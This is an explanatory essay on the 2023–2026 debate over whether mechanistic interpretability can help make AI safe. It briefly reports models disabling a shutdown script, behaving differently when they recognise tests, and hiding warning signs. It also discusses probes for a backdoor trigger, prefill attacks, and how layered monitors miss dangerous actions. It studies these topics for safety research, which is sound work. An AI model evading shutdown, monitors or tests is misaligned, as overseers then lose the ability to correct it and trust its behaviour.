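*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a later reply to Segerie, accepts that a model could in principle always hide its deception, just as someone can write a program that nobody can decipher. But training doesn't produce arbitrary programs. Nobody can prove useful facts about every possible program, yet engineers do verify important real ones, including versions of the Linux kernel. The systems that training produces may likewise be easier to check than the worst case.

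The same post also suggests that a network's large-scale behaviour may depend little on small details. An engineer can work out whether a bridge is stable without tracking the vibrations in its steel. If deception is a large-scale behaviour, and only a few such behaviours are active at a time, checking every word a model produces for deception could take little compute.

The post calls these ideas "plausible myths". Its author did not consider any of them more than 50% likely, and was most sympathetic to the worry that interpretability would arrive too late. The ideas are enough to answer someone who says interpretability can't work but, as the author acknowledged, they don't show that it deserves more effort than black-box testing or politics.

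### Where new researchers should go

Segerie thought that too many newcomers chose interpretability. ARENA, an AI safety training programme, had just ended, and fourteen of its sixteen research projects were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other technical hackathons. SERI MATS, one of the main mentoring programmes, had so many applicants for interpretability that some tried hard, failed to get in and lost motivation. Segerie also criticised himself for going into the field because it suited his mathematical background, without asking many questions, and for later sending too many students there.

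Someone who had run the latest round of ARENA objected to the use of its figures. The final projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and didn't have to be about safety. Many participants chose interpretability because they had spent time around people doing it. Another commenter thought interpretability was almost the only thing junior researchers could do productively. So the fourteen projects are weak evidence about where people end up working, though they show what attracted them. Although Ngo disagreed with Segerie, he concluded from the figures that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

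Segerie wanted more of these people to work on prevention. He expected the first AIs of human ability to do much of their dangerous planning in written English, which overseers could read, because they would not be able to plan a takeover in a single pass through the network. Fabien Roger, who had proposed this hypothesis, gave it a 20% chance of being true, while Segerie gave it about 60%. Segerie wanted developers and regulators to help make it true, for example by avoiding designs that reason in ways people can't read. Under another proposal, cognitive emulation, developers would build a capable system out of several weaker language models that send each other messages in plain English. Segerie admitted that this would probably be very hard to engineer, and that the models might still hide information in their messages.

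He most wanted coordination between companies and governments. People understand exactly how atomic bombs work, he wrote, and the bombs are still dangerous. He thought humanity would survive with enough coordination, but that no amount of interpretability could guarantee survival. He also suggested tests for dangerous capabilities, technical standards for regulation, public demonstrations of what AI can do, and a scientific panel like the one on climate change. His favourite theory of impact for interpretability was outreach, because interpretability attracts new people to AI safety and makes the subject easy to introduce.

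Ngo complained that Segerie had listed these alternatives without arguing for them. Segerie conceded that he had not made the positive case for governance and coordination, and said he hoped to do so in a later post. Ngo also thought most coordination research was shallow, in that it helps people act now but doesn't teach them how to act better in the long run. Segerie said he would happily put more into alignment once the world had dealt with the dangers of misuse and gross negligence.

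This was the weakest part of the post. It recommends moving people from interpretability to other fields, so it needs to estimate what they would achieve in each. Segerie examined interpretability entry by entry but mostly asserted the value of the alternatives.

### The charge that he attacked views nobody held

One commenter called the post a mixture of sensible arguments, unjustified assertions and "weird strawmen". Segerie had partly admitted this in his introduction, where he wrote that nobody supported some of the ideas he criticised, but that he needed to explain and criticise them to show where the difficulties lay. He apologised for the adversarial tone this created. Later in the post he argued that humanity would still be in danger even if researchers completely solved interpretability, and added that no one had ever claimed otherwise.

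However, the commenter chose a poor example of a strawman. The idea of catching deception by looking at random bits of a model is worded that way in Nanda's list, and Segerie had quoted the entry in full, though he hadn't looked for the best version of it. A month later, in the public discussion *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, he began with the same entry and said that the argument needed some "steelmanning", meaning that critics should first restate it in its strongest form. His opponent was Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research.

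Nanda had called his thoughts early and scattered, so refuting his exact words could do only limited damage to the field. Segerie's supporters complained in turn that the field's defenders shifted between a modest claim and a bold one.

### How Segerie graded his own claims

In the winter of 2024–25, Segerie reviewed *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* and graded most of its claims by how confident he was that he had been right. He was still very happy to have written it, but had become more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of progress in sparse autoencoders and in representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons.

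| Claim in 2023 | Confidence that it was right | His comment |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler methods usually do the job better | 30–70% | Basically right so far, but this may change |
| Interpretability is a poor guide to future systems | Over 90% | It still hadn't predicted them reliably |
| Auditing for deception is out of reach | 30–70% | Now a little too strong |
| The field pursues too many goals at once | 30–70% | Less important than it had seemed |
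| Success could speed up capabilities | 10–30% | Probably wrong |
| Useful results will be too dangerous to publish | Under 10% | Basically wrong |
| The field creates a false sense of control | 70–90% | People still overinterpret results |
| Outreach is its best theory of impact | 70–90% | Better control of models is now a rival |
| Newcomers should spread across more fields | Over 90% | Training programmes had broadened |
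| Coordination matters more | Over 90% | Unchanged |

Segerie backed down most clearly on the danger that interpretability would advance AI capabilities. He now thought that sparse autoencoders, even if they became useful, probably wouldn't make AI much more capable. Researchers had used an interpretability finding to design a new architecture, but he doubted that it would matter much compared with building larger models. Using interpretability to remove abilities from a model also seemed easier than using it to add them. His one remaining reservation was that interpretability might lead to a new kind of AI that learns from much less data.

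But his original warning was about what would happen once interpretability became useful, and he said it had not yet beaten older methods on any realistic practical task. The lack of harm up to then is therefore weak evidence about what successful interpretability would do. His point about removing abilities is a better reason, because it concerns what the tools are suited to.

On deception, he noted that the first major audits had come from studies of behaviour, including a small demonstration by Apollo Research that relied only on prompts. He thought the claim should now be that auditing for deception is much simpler without interpretability. He was surprised by how well the probes that detected the hidden year trigger worked in new situations, but he wanted to know whether they would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful.

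Segerie also softened his view of microscope AI. In 2023 he had cited a study of the chess program AlphaZero that looked only for concepts people already knew. Later that year, Schut and colleagues found new concepts inside AlphaZero and taught them to skilled human players. Segerie called the work very cool, but expected that future general-purpose AIs would teach people such things directly. He also conceded part of Ngo's case, saying he should have been more charitable about the value of scientific understanding.

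He illustrated the false sense of control with a recent example from Casper, who reported that a policy memo had dismissed AI safety advocates on the grounds that mechanistic interpretability was already solved.

Segerie mostly withdrew or softened his claims about what interpretability couldn't do or what harm it would cause, and kept his claims about where people should work. The high grades he gave those priorities deserve some caution, because he was grading his own work and a year and a half of events can hardly refute the judgement that newcomers should spread out or that coordination matters more. By then he had also co-founded the French Center for AI Safety to pursue the strategy he had recommended.

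### A second critique, from the study of complex systems

Segerie had advised researchers to ask what Dan Hendrycks would do, and pointed out that Hendrycks was not doing interpretability. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made his own case in May 2025 in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, written with Laura Hiscott. Google DeepMind had recently given less priority to sparse autoencoders, while Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for more interpretability research and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that the field had failed because it rested on a mistaken assumption.

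Mechanistic interpretability researchers assume they can understand an AI by taking it apart into simple mechanisms. Hendrycks and Hiscott compared large models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. In such systems, many weak interactions produce patterns that no single component explains. People can't fully explain their own decisions either. A driver who picks one of two similar parking spaces often can't say why, because many small influences played a part.

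They also argued that an explanation can't be both complete and short. They doubted that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights fill terabytes, to a paragraph of about a kilobyte. If someone could, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. A summary that keeps only the main features leaves out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

The point about unusual cases matters more for safety, and Segerie had not made it in this form. The point about length applies only if the explanation has to fit in a person's head. A kilobyte is a billionth of a terabyte, whereas Greenblatt's version of success allowed an explanation a thousandth of the model's size. Olah had expected one as long as the core of an operating system. People could search 200,000 pages for the answer to a particular question without holding them all in mind, as engineers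 do with large programs.

For evidence, Hendrycks and Hiscott went through the field's record:

- Feature visualisation, introduced in 2015, produces images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. The images were often too strange to interpret, and many neurons responded to unrelated things.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a decision. In 2020, researchers found that some of these maps barely changed when they replaced layers of the model with random numbers.
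- In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT. The pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text.
- In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The components they found explained less when the format of the task changed slightly.

They concluded that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent", and added that sparse autoencoders had disappointed too. The BERT and Chinchilla results support this conclusion best, because in both cases the role researchers had proposed for particular components held only under narrow conditions. Saliency maps are less relevant because they show which parts of the input mattered, not which components produced the output. Their verdict also leaves out the chess concepts that Schut and colleagues found, which Segerie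 had accepted as a real success.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still wanted researchers to look inside models. In their AI Frontiers article, they recommended representation engineering, which Hendrycks had helped to develop. They said that he and others had used it to make models more honest, more resistant to attack, and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects. They argued that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, so people can learn more from the organisation of the network than from any single part.

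Their view is close to that of Greenblatt, who also expected more from high-level methods, and further from that of Segerie, who hoped that nobody would need to examine a model's internals. They would let some mechanistic research continue with fewer resources, but would plan on the assumption that it won't succeed.

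## The 2025 split between modest, task-tested aims and full understanding

Neel Nanda, one of the field's best-known researchers, had compiled the list of nineteen theories in 2022 and had since moved to Google DeepMind. In the month that Hendrycks and Hiscott's article appeared, he publicly gave up one of the field's main hopes, arguing in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that no current line of research, including interpretability, would give people a highly reliable way to tell whether a superintelligent system is safe. In December his team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended that goal the same week.

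### One layer of defence among several

In 2025 Nanda argued that people who consider looking inside a model the only reliable check see the deep flaws in black-box tests but overlook equally deep flaws in interpretability. He had once shared their view, which rests on the idea that thoughts are harder to fake than words.

SAEs and similar tools reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly, and the part they lose could matter. There is also no known correct answer to check an explanation against. Models seem to combine some clean, readable structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and Nanda could only guess that deception would be in the clean part. Showing that something is absent is especially hard, because even if a researcher understands 99% of a model, it could be in the other 1%. Nanda also repeated the old worry that a model might learn to evade the tools.

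One reader suggested that if researchers understood nearly all of a model, they could deal with the missing 1% by running only the part they understood. Another reader agreed in principle, but knew of no explanation that captured more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts that researchers had chosen to explain.

Nanda's claim is narrower than his title. He used "high reliability" to mean roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he was talking about superintelligence and about research done by people. He wasn't very confident about what the field might achieve after a breakthrough or with many AIs doing the research. He thought black-box methods would also fall short of high reliability. Interpretability could still help with earlier systems that are dangerous but less capable, which he considered enough reason to invest in it.

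He therefore wanted developers to combine several imperfect methods. A weak method helps if it catches some cases that the others miss. Suppose an AI that reads a model's written reasoning misses 10% of dangerous actions, and a probe misses 40%. If the misses are independent and either alarm triggers an investigation, only 4% of dangerous actions get past both. If the probe misses every action that the AI misses, 10% still get past.

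Nanda also suggested using a probe as a cheap first filter, so that the expensive reader runs only when the probe fires. This saves money, but with the same figures it would let 46% of dangerous actions through, because the reader would never check the ones the probe missed. A developer who uses a probe this way has to set it to fire very readily and accept more false alarms.

Interpretability could also strengthen black-box tests, for example by changing whether a model treats a situation as a test. It could suggest explanations when a model behaves strangely, such as by putting a vulnerability in critical code. Researchers could then check those explanations by other means, so they wouldn't have to trust the tool completely. Nanda went further in a podcast interview that summer, which the host, Robert Wiblin, summarized by saying that the most ambitious vision Nanda had once had for the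 field was "probably dead".

### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Nanda's team set out its new approach in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the start of December 2025. The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. SAEs still had substantial errors that showed no sign of going away. When researchers disabled one component of a model, others often compensated, which made the results hard to interpret. Most techniques also worked poorly on large models that write long chains of reasoning and use tools. Some researchers had designed models to be easier to interpret, but the team saw no sign that these would become efficient enough to compete with the most advanced ones.

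Models had also become more interesting to study because they now showed signs of scheming and of recognising when they were being tested, which researchers could previously discuss only in theory. The team wanted its work to pay off within about ten years, and particularly valued results within two to five, in case AGI came soon.

The team had also learned from its work on SAEs. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the new strategy, Nanda (2025) said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to make the SAEs' copies more accurate. He said he learned more once the team asked what SAEs could do.

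The new procedure starts with a theory of change. The researchers use it to choose a "North Star", a long-range goal that would help AGI go well, and then a proxy task, which stands in for that goal and can be measured on existing models. If the North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems, the proxy task might be to train a model to have a specific goal and ask researchers who haven't been told the goal to find it.

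A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researchers believe they were closer to the North Star. The team warned that a task can stop being a good proxy once people try hard to score well on it. A lie detector that reacts only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

One commenter thought that real problems in existing models were often poor proxies for problems in future ones, because future models will be better at recognising what researchers are doing. In a prefill attack, for instance, researchers make a model begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and let it continue, which works on models that don't recognise the tactic. The commenter suggested training a model to recognise prefill attacks and testing methods on it. A co-author of the post replied that such artificial models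 are useful for testing a specific prediction, but doubted that discoveries from exploring them freely would apply elsewhere.

Once they have a task, researchers should try the simplest methods first: prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probing. They should develop something more complicated only if these fail. When the team investigated why a model had disabled a script that would shut it down, reading its reasoning and changing the prompt were enough.

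Researchers can also start from curiosity, in a setting that seems likely to matter for future systems. But they should set a time limit, usually two weeks for the team, and then look for a task that tests what they have found. If they can't find one, they should extend the limit at most once.

In one project of this kind, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning-trained model with its base model. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider. When made to continue from "Wait", the base model also reconsidered fairly well. Perhaps it already had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. To test this, the researchers let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial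 part of the reasoning model's performance.

The best-known success the team cited began with an open question rather than a proxy task. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards thinking it was in real use. They used a simple steering vector to make the model less aware that it was being tested, which exposed misbehaviour that the tests had missed. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but is wary of focusing on them during the research. Researchers on another project he supervised spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" before they found anything definite.

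The DeepMind team thought Lindsey's group could work under looser rules because it had early access to new models and unusually good judgement. That is plausible, but it means the case for the time limit depends on the DeepMind team's own experience of wasted months, not on the example the team used to introduce its approach.

### A project from goal to result

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang followed the procedure more closely in a project that the team supervised. The project aimed to give developers more control over what a model learns from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The examples sometimes contain a spurious cue, a pattern that accompanies the right answers but isn't what the developer wants to teach. For example, a very capable model might detect hints that it is being trained and learn to behave well only when they are present. The developer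 may not be able to remove every hint.

The North Star was therefore to control fine-tuning when nobody can remove the cue. For the proxy task, Casademunt and Juang trained a model on data where every example contained the cue, and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. If some examples had lacked the cue, a model that relied on it would have gotten those wrong, and training would have corrected it. Because the cue was always there, a model that relied on it could fit the data as well as one that learned the right lesson.

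Several ideas failed. One was to remove the unwanted concept from the gradients, the signals that tell training how to adjust each weight. The researchers also tried different datasets. In the method they settled on, known as CAFT, they find the directions in activation space that represent the unwanted concept and remove them from the model's activations during fine-tuning. For a single direction *v* of length 1, an activation *h* becomes:

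*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

The strength of the concept in the activation is *h*·*v*. If *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and *h* is (2, 1), the strength is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the new activation is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). A later layer that reads the concept along *v* now gets zero. Relying on the cue no longer helps the model fit the data, so training favours the other lesson.

Casademunt and Juang used this to prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Developers could use this result without understanding the rest of the network, but someone still has to identify the unwanted concept. The team warned that enough training pressure will break any such intervention, and that developers may do better to improve their data. Developers would also have to change their standard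 training software to use the method in production.

Researchers can also try to correct a model after fine-tuning has made it misaligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a test on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. Fine-tuning on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering it towards honesty, with a direction taken from the original model, reduced the rate to 24.2% by one method and 20.8% by another. The steered model scored 79.4% and 74.6% on a test of honesty, above the original model's 56.3%, so measuring honesty alone would have missed the remaining misalignment.

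### Giving up on reverse engineering

The DeepMind team raised the objection "Aren't you just giving up?" It answered that technically it was, because it was giving up on complete reverse engineering. But its real goal was for AGI to go well, and it thought more modest work was a better way to achieve that. It still wanted some ambitious work to continue as one approach among several, but thought most additional researchers would do more good by working on safety tasks with modern models.

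This advice depends on how many people already do each kind of work. The team found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering was overcrowded, but was more confident that curiosity-driven work in general was too popular.

The team also widened its scope. It used "mechanistic" for work with a model's internals, and "interpretability" for work that explains a model's behaviour. This gives four kinds of research:

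| | To explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| With internals | Mechanistic interpretability, such as tracing a circuit | Steering a model or monitoring it with probes |
| With inputs and outputs only | Reading written reasoning, prefill attacks | Most ordinary machine learning |

The team's earlier work was both mechanistic and about interpretability. Its scope now included work that was either or both, which left out only ordinary machine learning. It had been pleasantly surprised by how well black-box methods worked, and no longer believed that looking inside a model was inherently more rigorous.

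When asked whether this was still mechanistic interpretability, the team said that it wasn't and that the question was the wrong one. It cared about what its researchers could do with their skills. That is a reasonable way to run a team, but when its researchers solve a problem by reading a model's written reasoning, their success isn't evidence that studying circuits is valuable.

The team's theories of impact also changed. In a companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, Google DeepMind proposed investigating individual cases of bad behaviour to find out whether a model was scheming or merely confused. The goal is "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Researchers would gather evidence about one action, such as a suspicious change to monitoring code, and wouldn't have to prove that the model contains no deception anywhere. This avoids the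 problem of proving absence that Nanda had raised in May, but it gives up on the audit that would have certified a model as safe, and it requires someone to notice a suspicious action first.

### Ngo's complaint about planning for impact

Richard Ngo had told Segerie in 2023 that nobody could have foreseen the uses of electricity, and he made a similar complaint about the DeepMind post. He argued that thinking in terms of theories of change, comparative advantage and results within ten years steers people away from important science. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them.

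He also complained that much of AI safety no longer even tried to solve alignment, and that everyone seemed to have given up. He later clarified that he mainly meant other work, such as tests of dangerous capabilities and alarming demonstrations, and that he considered pragmatic interpretability considerably more principled.

Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's head of AGI safety and alignment, wanted Ngo to acknowledge that many people simply disagreed with him and believed a series of limited improvements could substantially reduce the risk. Shah thought the vast majority of progress in the world happened this way. He said several approaches could make the difference between catastrophe and safety, including monitoring models' written reasoning and controlling models that might be misaligned.

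Ngo then distinguished engineering from science. He used "science" to mean work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and that people would know had succeeded before they relied on it. Ambitious interpretability had aimed to be science in this sense. He saw pragmatic interpretability as engineering, and worried that it would drift towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and the leaders of AI companies. He thought engineering would need luck to reduce risk and could easily do harm. Mechanistic interpretability was one of only two areas of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him.

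Shah answered that almost any area of AI safety, including the scientific ones, had at least a 10% chance of making things worse. He judged the work by its expected effect, which he thought was clearly positive. So the two disagreed mainly about how much to worry that useful-looking work might backfire, a question about AI safety work in general that no interpretability result would settle.

The DeepMind team partly agreed with Ngo. It accepted that the biggest discoveries might come from undirected exploration and that some researchers should pursue it, but its members disagreed about how many.

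### The case for full understanding

Gao (2025) replied to the pragmatic turn on 5 December, in a personal capacity, with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The reply drew an analogy with debugging. A programmer who prints a few values each time a program runs learns a little from each run and can build up a misleading picture. With a debugger, the programmer can inspect the program's whole state and often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thought mechanistic understanding would be similarly useful for questions that are hard to settle from behaviour, such as whether a model is scheming.

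He also wanted knowledge that would still apply when AI looked very different. People who repair software by switching settings until it works don't know when it will fail again. If developers understand why an alignment method works, they are more likely to know which changes would break it. Gao thought some pragmatic methods would definitely fail at some point, and that their users were hoping they would last long enough.

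The DeepMind team had stressed the need for feedback, and Gao argued that ambitious work had it too. Researchers can replace a feature's real activations with those predicted from its written explanation and see whether the model still performs well. They can also test whether a circuit is faithful, meaning that it really produces the behaviour. But every existing technique scored zero on the strictest tests available. Gao took this to mean that the field has plenty of room to measure progress by moving to stricter tests as its methods improve. The zero scores also show how far the field was from full understanding.

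### Circuits in networks made mostly of zeros

Gao's main evidence came from a paper he had published a month earlier, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The team trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few input and output connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

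The researchers wrote twenty simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well when they fixed every other component at its average value. These circuits were about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. Performance collapsed when the researchers disabled only the circuit, so the circuit was both sufficient and necessary for the task.

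The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron responds positively to any opening quotation mark. A second responds positively to a double mark and negatively to a single one. When the model has to close the quotation, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. A positive value leads to a double mark, and a negative value to a single one.

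Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested, which determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. In a text of ten tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the threshold separates the two cases. But in a text of forty tokens, two open brackets give only 0.05, so the model would probably treat the nested list as flat and close only one bracket.

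(The numbers are illustrative.) The researchers predicted this error from the circuit, and the full model made it. They could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. The error on long lists also appeared in ordinary models of similar ability. These successful predictions are stronger evidence of understanding than the size of the circuits, because nobody had used the failures to construct the explanation.

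Gao compared this with the 2022 work on indirect object identification, which found the GPT-2 circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John". Segerie had thought that circuit irrelevant to deception. It contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels, and the work included no attempt to explain the layers between them. With the new method, about half a dozen channels and neurons were enough to explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity.

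Gao and colleagues also tested faithfulness somewhat more strictly. They replaced the components outside the circuit with their averages over all the training data. In 2022 researchers had used averages over examples of the task, so those components could still carry information that all the examples shared.

The comparison favours the new method partly because Gao's group trained its models to be readable, whereas the 2022 researchers studied GPT-2, an existing model. Gao acknowledged the difference but thought the method could probably be extended to existing models. The group also chose the three circuits it examined by hand because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Even among these, the bracket-counting circuit was harder to isolate because its components had hundreds of other connections to the rest of the network.

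A larger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues did not expect them ever to match the most advanced models. They also struggled to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They warned that capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture, which would limit what ambitious interpretability can achieve.

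Gao and colleagues hoped to use sparse models to learn about ordinary ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translated the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. This worked less well on a second task. They also suggested training a bridged model only on situations that matter for safety, such as deception. Gao's longer-term plan was to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, and use it to learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

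Others extended this work in 2026. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models. This responds to Gao's concern, raised in December, that randomly chosen neurons and connections were much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* also pursues more efficient ways of finding circuits. But *AlgZoo*, a January 2026 post, presented models with fewer than 1,500 weights that nobody had yet interpreted.

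### What counts as full understanding

A commenter on Gao's post asked what "full understanding" meant. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, it looks impossible, because models absorb more of the world's detail than anyone can hold in mind. Even if the person could look up the relevant parts and take as long as they needed, they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer, which again requires knowing the whole model.

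The remaining option is to settle for answers that are well supported but not certain. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this, but had seen that it is difficult in practice because components can compensate for or work against one another. The commenter also asked why, if supporters of full understanding have retreated to this position, their work should not be called pragmatic.

The objection is right that the goal is vague, and Gao wrote that he had no watertight definition of it. But the two camps would judge the same project differently. Gao would count a more faithful circuit as progress even if it had no use yet, while the DeepMind team wanted to judge ambitious work by what it achieves on tasks. The commenter didn't want ambitious work to stop either, and thought many of its methods were more likely to apply to very different future AI systems.

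Another commenter gave a better reason to keep aiming for full understanding. Pragmatic methods usually select or train models against a warning sign, with the familiar risk that models learn to hide it. Someone who understands what went wrong might be able to correct the cause, and might be harder to fool. Gao's group had not tested this, since it studied behavior that models had no reason to hide, such as how they close quotation marks.

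### AI interpreters and the 2026 objection to task scores

Jacob Steinhardt (2025) criticized both camps in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*. He wrote that pragmatic work paid too little attention to how networks build complex computations out of simpler ones, and that full reverse engineering was very indirect and possibly impossible. He proposed training AI assistants to interpret models. Researchers would choose a task, such as predicting the effect of changing an activation, that an assistant can do well only if it learns something important about a model's internals. They would then train the assistant on very large amounts of data.

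In his group's version, called a Predictive Concept Decoder, an encoder reduces a model's activations to a short list of active concepts. A decoder receives only this list and uses it to predict what the model will do or to answer questions about the model, so people can inspect what the answers depend on. The assistant can also improve with more computing power, which Steinhardt considered an important advantage over explanations that people work out by hand.

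If this works, the assistant will have the most complete understanding of the model, and people will get only the answers they can extract from it. The commenter on Gao's post explicitly did not count this kind of delegation as full human understanding. Such delegation may be good enough for safety if people can test the answers, but someone then has to check the assistant as well as the model.

In May 2026, the essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objected to a similar method, Natural Language Autoencoders, which Anthropic had just released. The method uses a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences. The essay argues that such work risks failing at both explanation and monitoring. Nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a given description, so the method doesn't explain the model. The language model may also describe content that isn't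 in the activation, which makes the method risky for monitoring. Anthropic's researchers had acknowledged both limitations.

The essay blames the way pragmatic interpretability measures success. Researchers do the extra work of using a model's internals, but their results compete with those of black-box methods that don't require this work. The projects that survive are the ones that improve a score, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. Eventually people recognise only "the metric moved" as progress. The essay concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

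The DeepMind post had already partly addressed this concern. Some of its proxy tasks test an explanation by using it to make predictions, such as finding a small change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving people. A researcher who does well on such a task has learned something about the model, as Gao's group had when it predicted which lists would confuse its bracket counter. The essay's warning applies more strongly to tasks such as lowering the rate of misaligned answers, where a steering vector can succeed without teaching researchers anything about the model. Because the essay's evidence comes from a single method, it identifies a risk in how the field rewards researchers but doesn't establish that understanding has already suffered.

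## Whether an inventory of a model's features could show it is safe

Supporters of full understanding have long hoped for enumerative safety, in which they could check a complete list of a model's features and guarantee that the model will never do certain things. Behavioural tests can't guarantee this, because they cover only the situations that testers think to try.

### From a list of features to a promise

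In 2022, alongside their small models of superposition, Elhage and colleagues proposed making a complete list of a model's features. They wanted confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and they didn't know how anyone could show this. The list would let researchers make claims about every feature at once, and it might also expose "unknown unknowns", the dangers nobody had thought to test for. It would be easy to make in a model without superposition, because each neuron would represent one feature. They therefore counted any method of listing all the features as a solution to superposition.

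A year later, Olah (2023) explained in *Interpretability Dreams* why machine learning has no ready-made way to support a promise that a model is safe. Researchers normally measure a model's average performance on data like its training data, but a safety promise has to hold in the worst case, on inputs unlike any that people have tried. With a complete set of the model's features, researchers might be able to check the features instead of the endless possible inputs. Olah limited the aim to "deliberate" failures, said it was very unclear how to define those, and called the proposal "vague, highly speculative".

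Neither work sets the idea out as a formal argument, but it needs four premises:

- Decomposition: features, and the circuits that connect them, make up every computation that matters for safety.
- Completeness: researchers have a list of all these features and circuits.
- Checking: researchers can tell whether each item on the list is dangerous, and none is.
- Assembly: a model made only of harmless items will not behave dangerously.

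Segerie thought the strategy was doomed. In *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, he told readers short of time to read only his critique of it, which was the part he was most confident about.

### Recognising a dangerous feature

Segerie's highest-ranked objection is to the checking premise. If a researcher finds a feature in an image model that responds to guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may simply be able to recognise a dangerous object. A deception feature is just as ambiguous, since a language model needs something like it to follow the plot of a spy novel. Segerie concluded that no feature is good or bad in itself, so searching a list for bad ones is pointless.

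Elhage and colleagues had anticipated this in a footnote. They expected any model that represents the world to represent unsavoury behaviour too, so they hoped to show that a model's deception features play no part in particular circuits, perhaps including those that decide what it tells its user, rather than that it has no such features. Anthropic researchers Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) later found features for lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

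The defenders agree with Segerie about single features and propose checking how features are connected. That is a good answer in principle, but it makes the job much bigger. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, which form about 578 trillion pairs. The two features in most pairs are presumably unrelated, but someone would have to establish that and also know which circuits must not include the deception features.

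### Whether features are the right units

Segerie also objected that "feature" has no settled definition. This is a problem for the decomposition premise, and also for completeness, because nobody can tell whether a list of features is complete without knowing what counts as a feature.

A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, developed this objection in the 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The essay accepts that models represent many things as directions, but enumerative safety needs the much stronger claim that models represent everything this way and that each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. The essay gives the example of a counter, the number a program uses to track how many times it has repeated a step. If a model had a direction for something similar, as it might, a researcher who read the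 passages on which it was most active would struggle to name it. The direction would stand for nothing in the text and would make sense only to someone who knew the procedure that used it.

Other knowledge might have no direction. A chess program could contain an explicit rule about how knights move, which it looks up and applies. Or it could have a collection of circuits and habits that together produce legal knight moves, without the rule being written anywhere. The essay takes this distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If dangerous know-how can be tacit in this way, a list of features could omit it no matter how long the list is.

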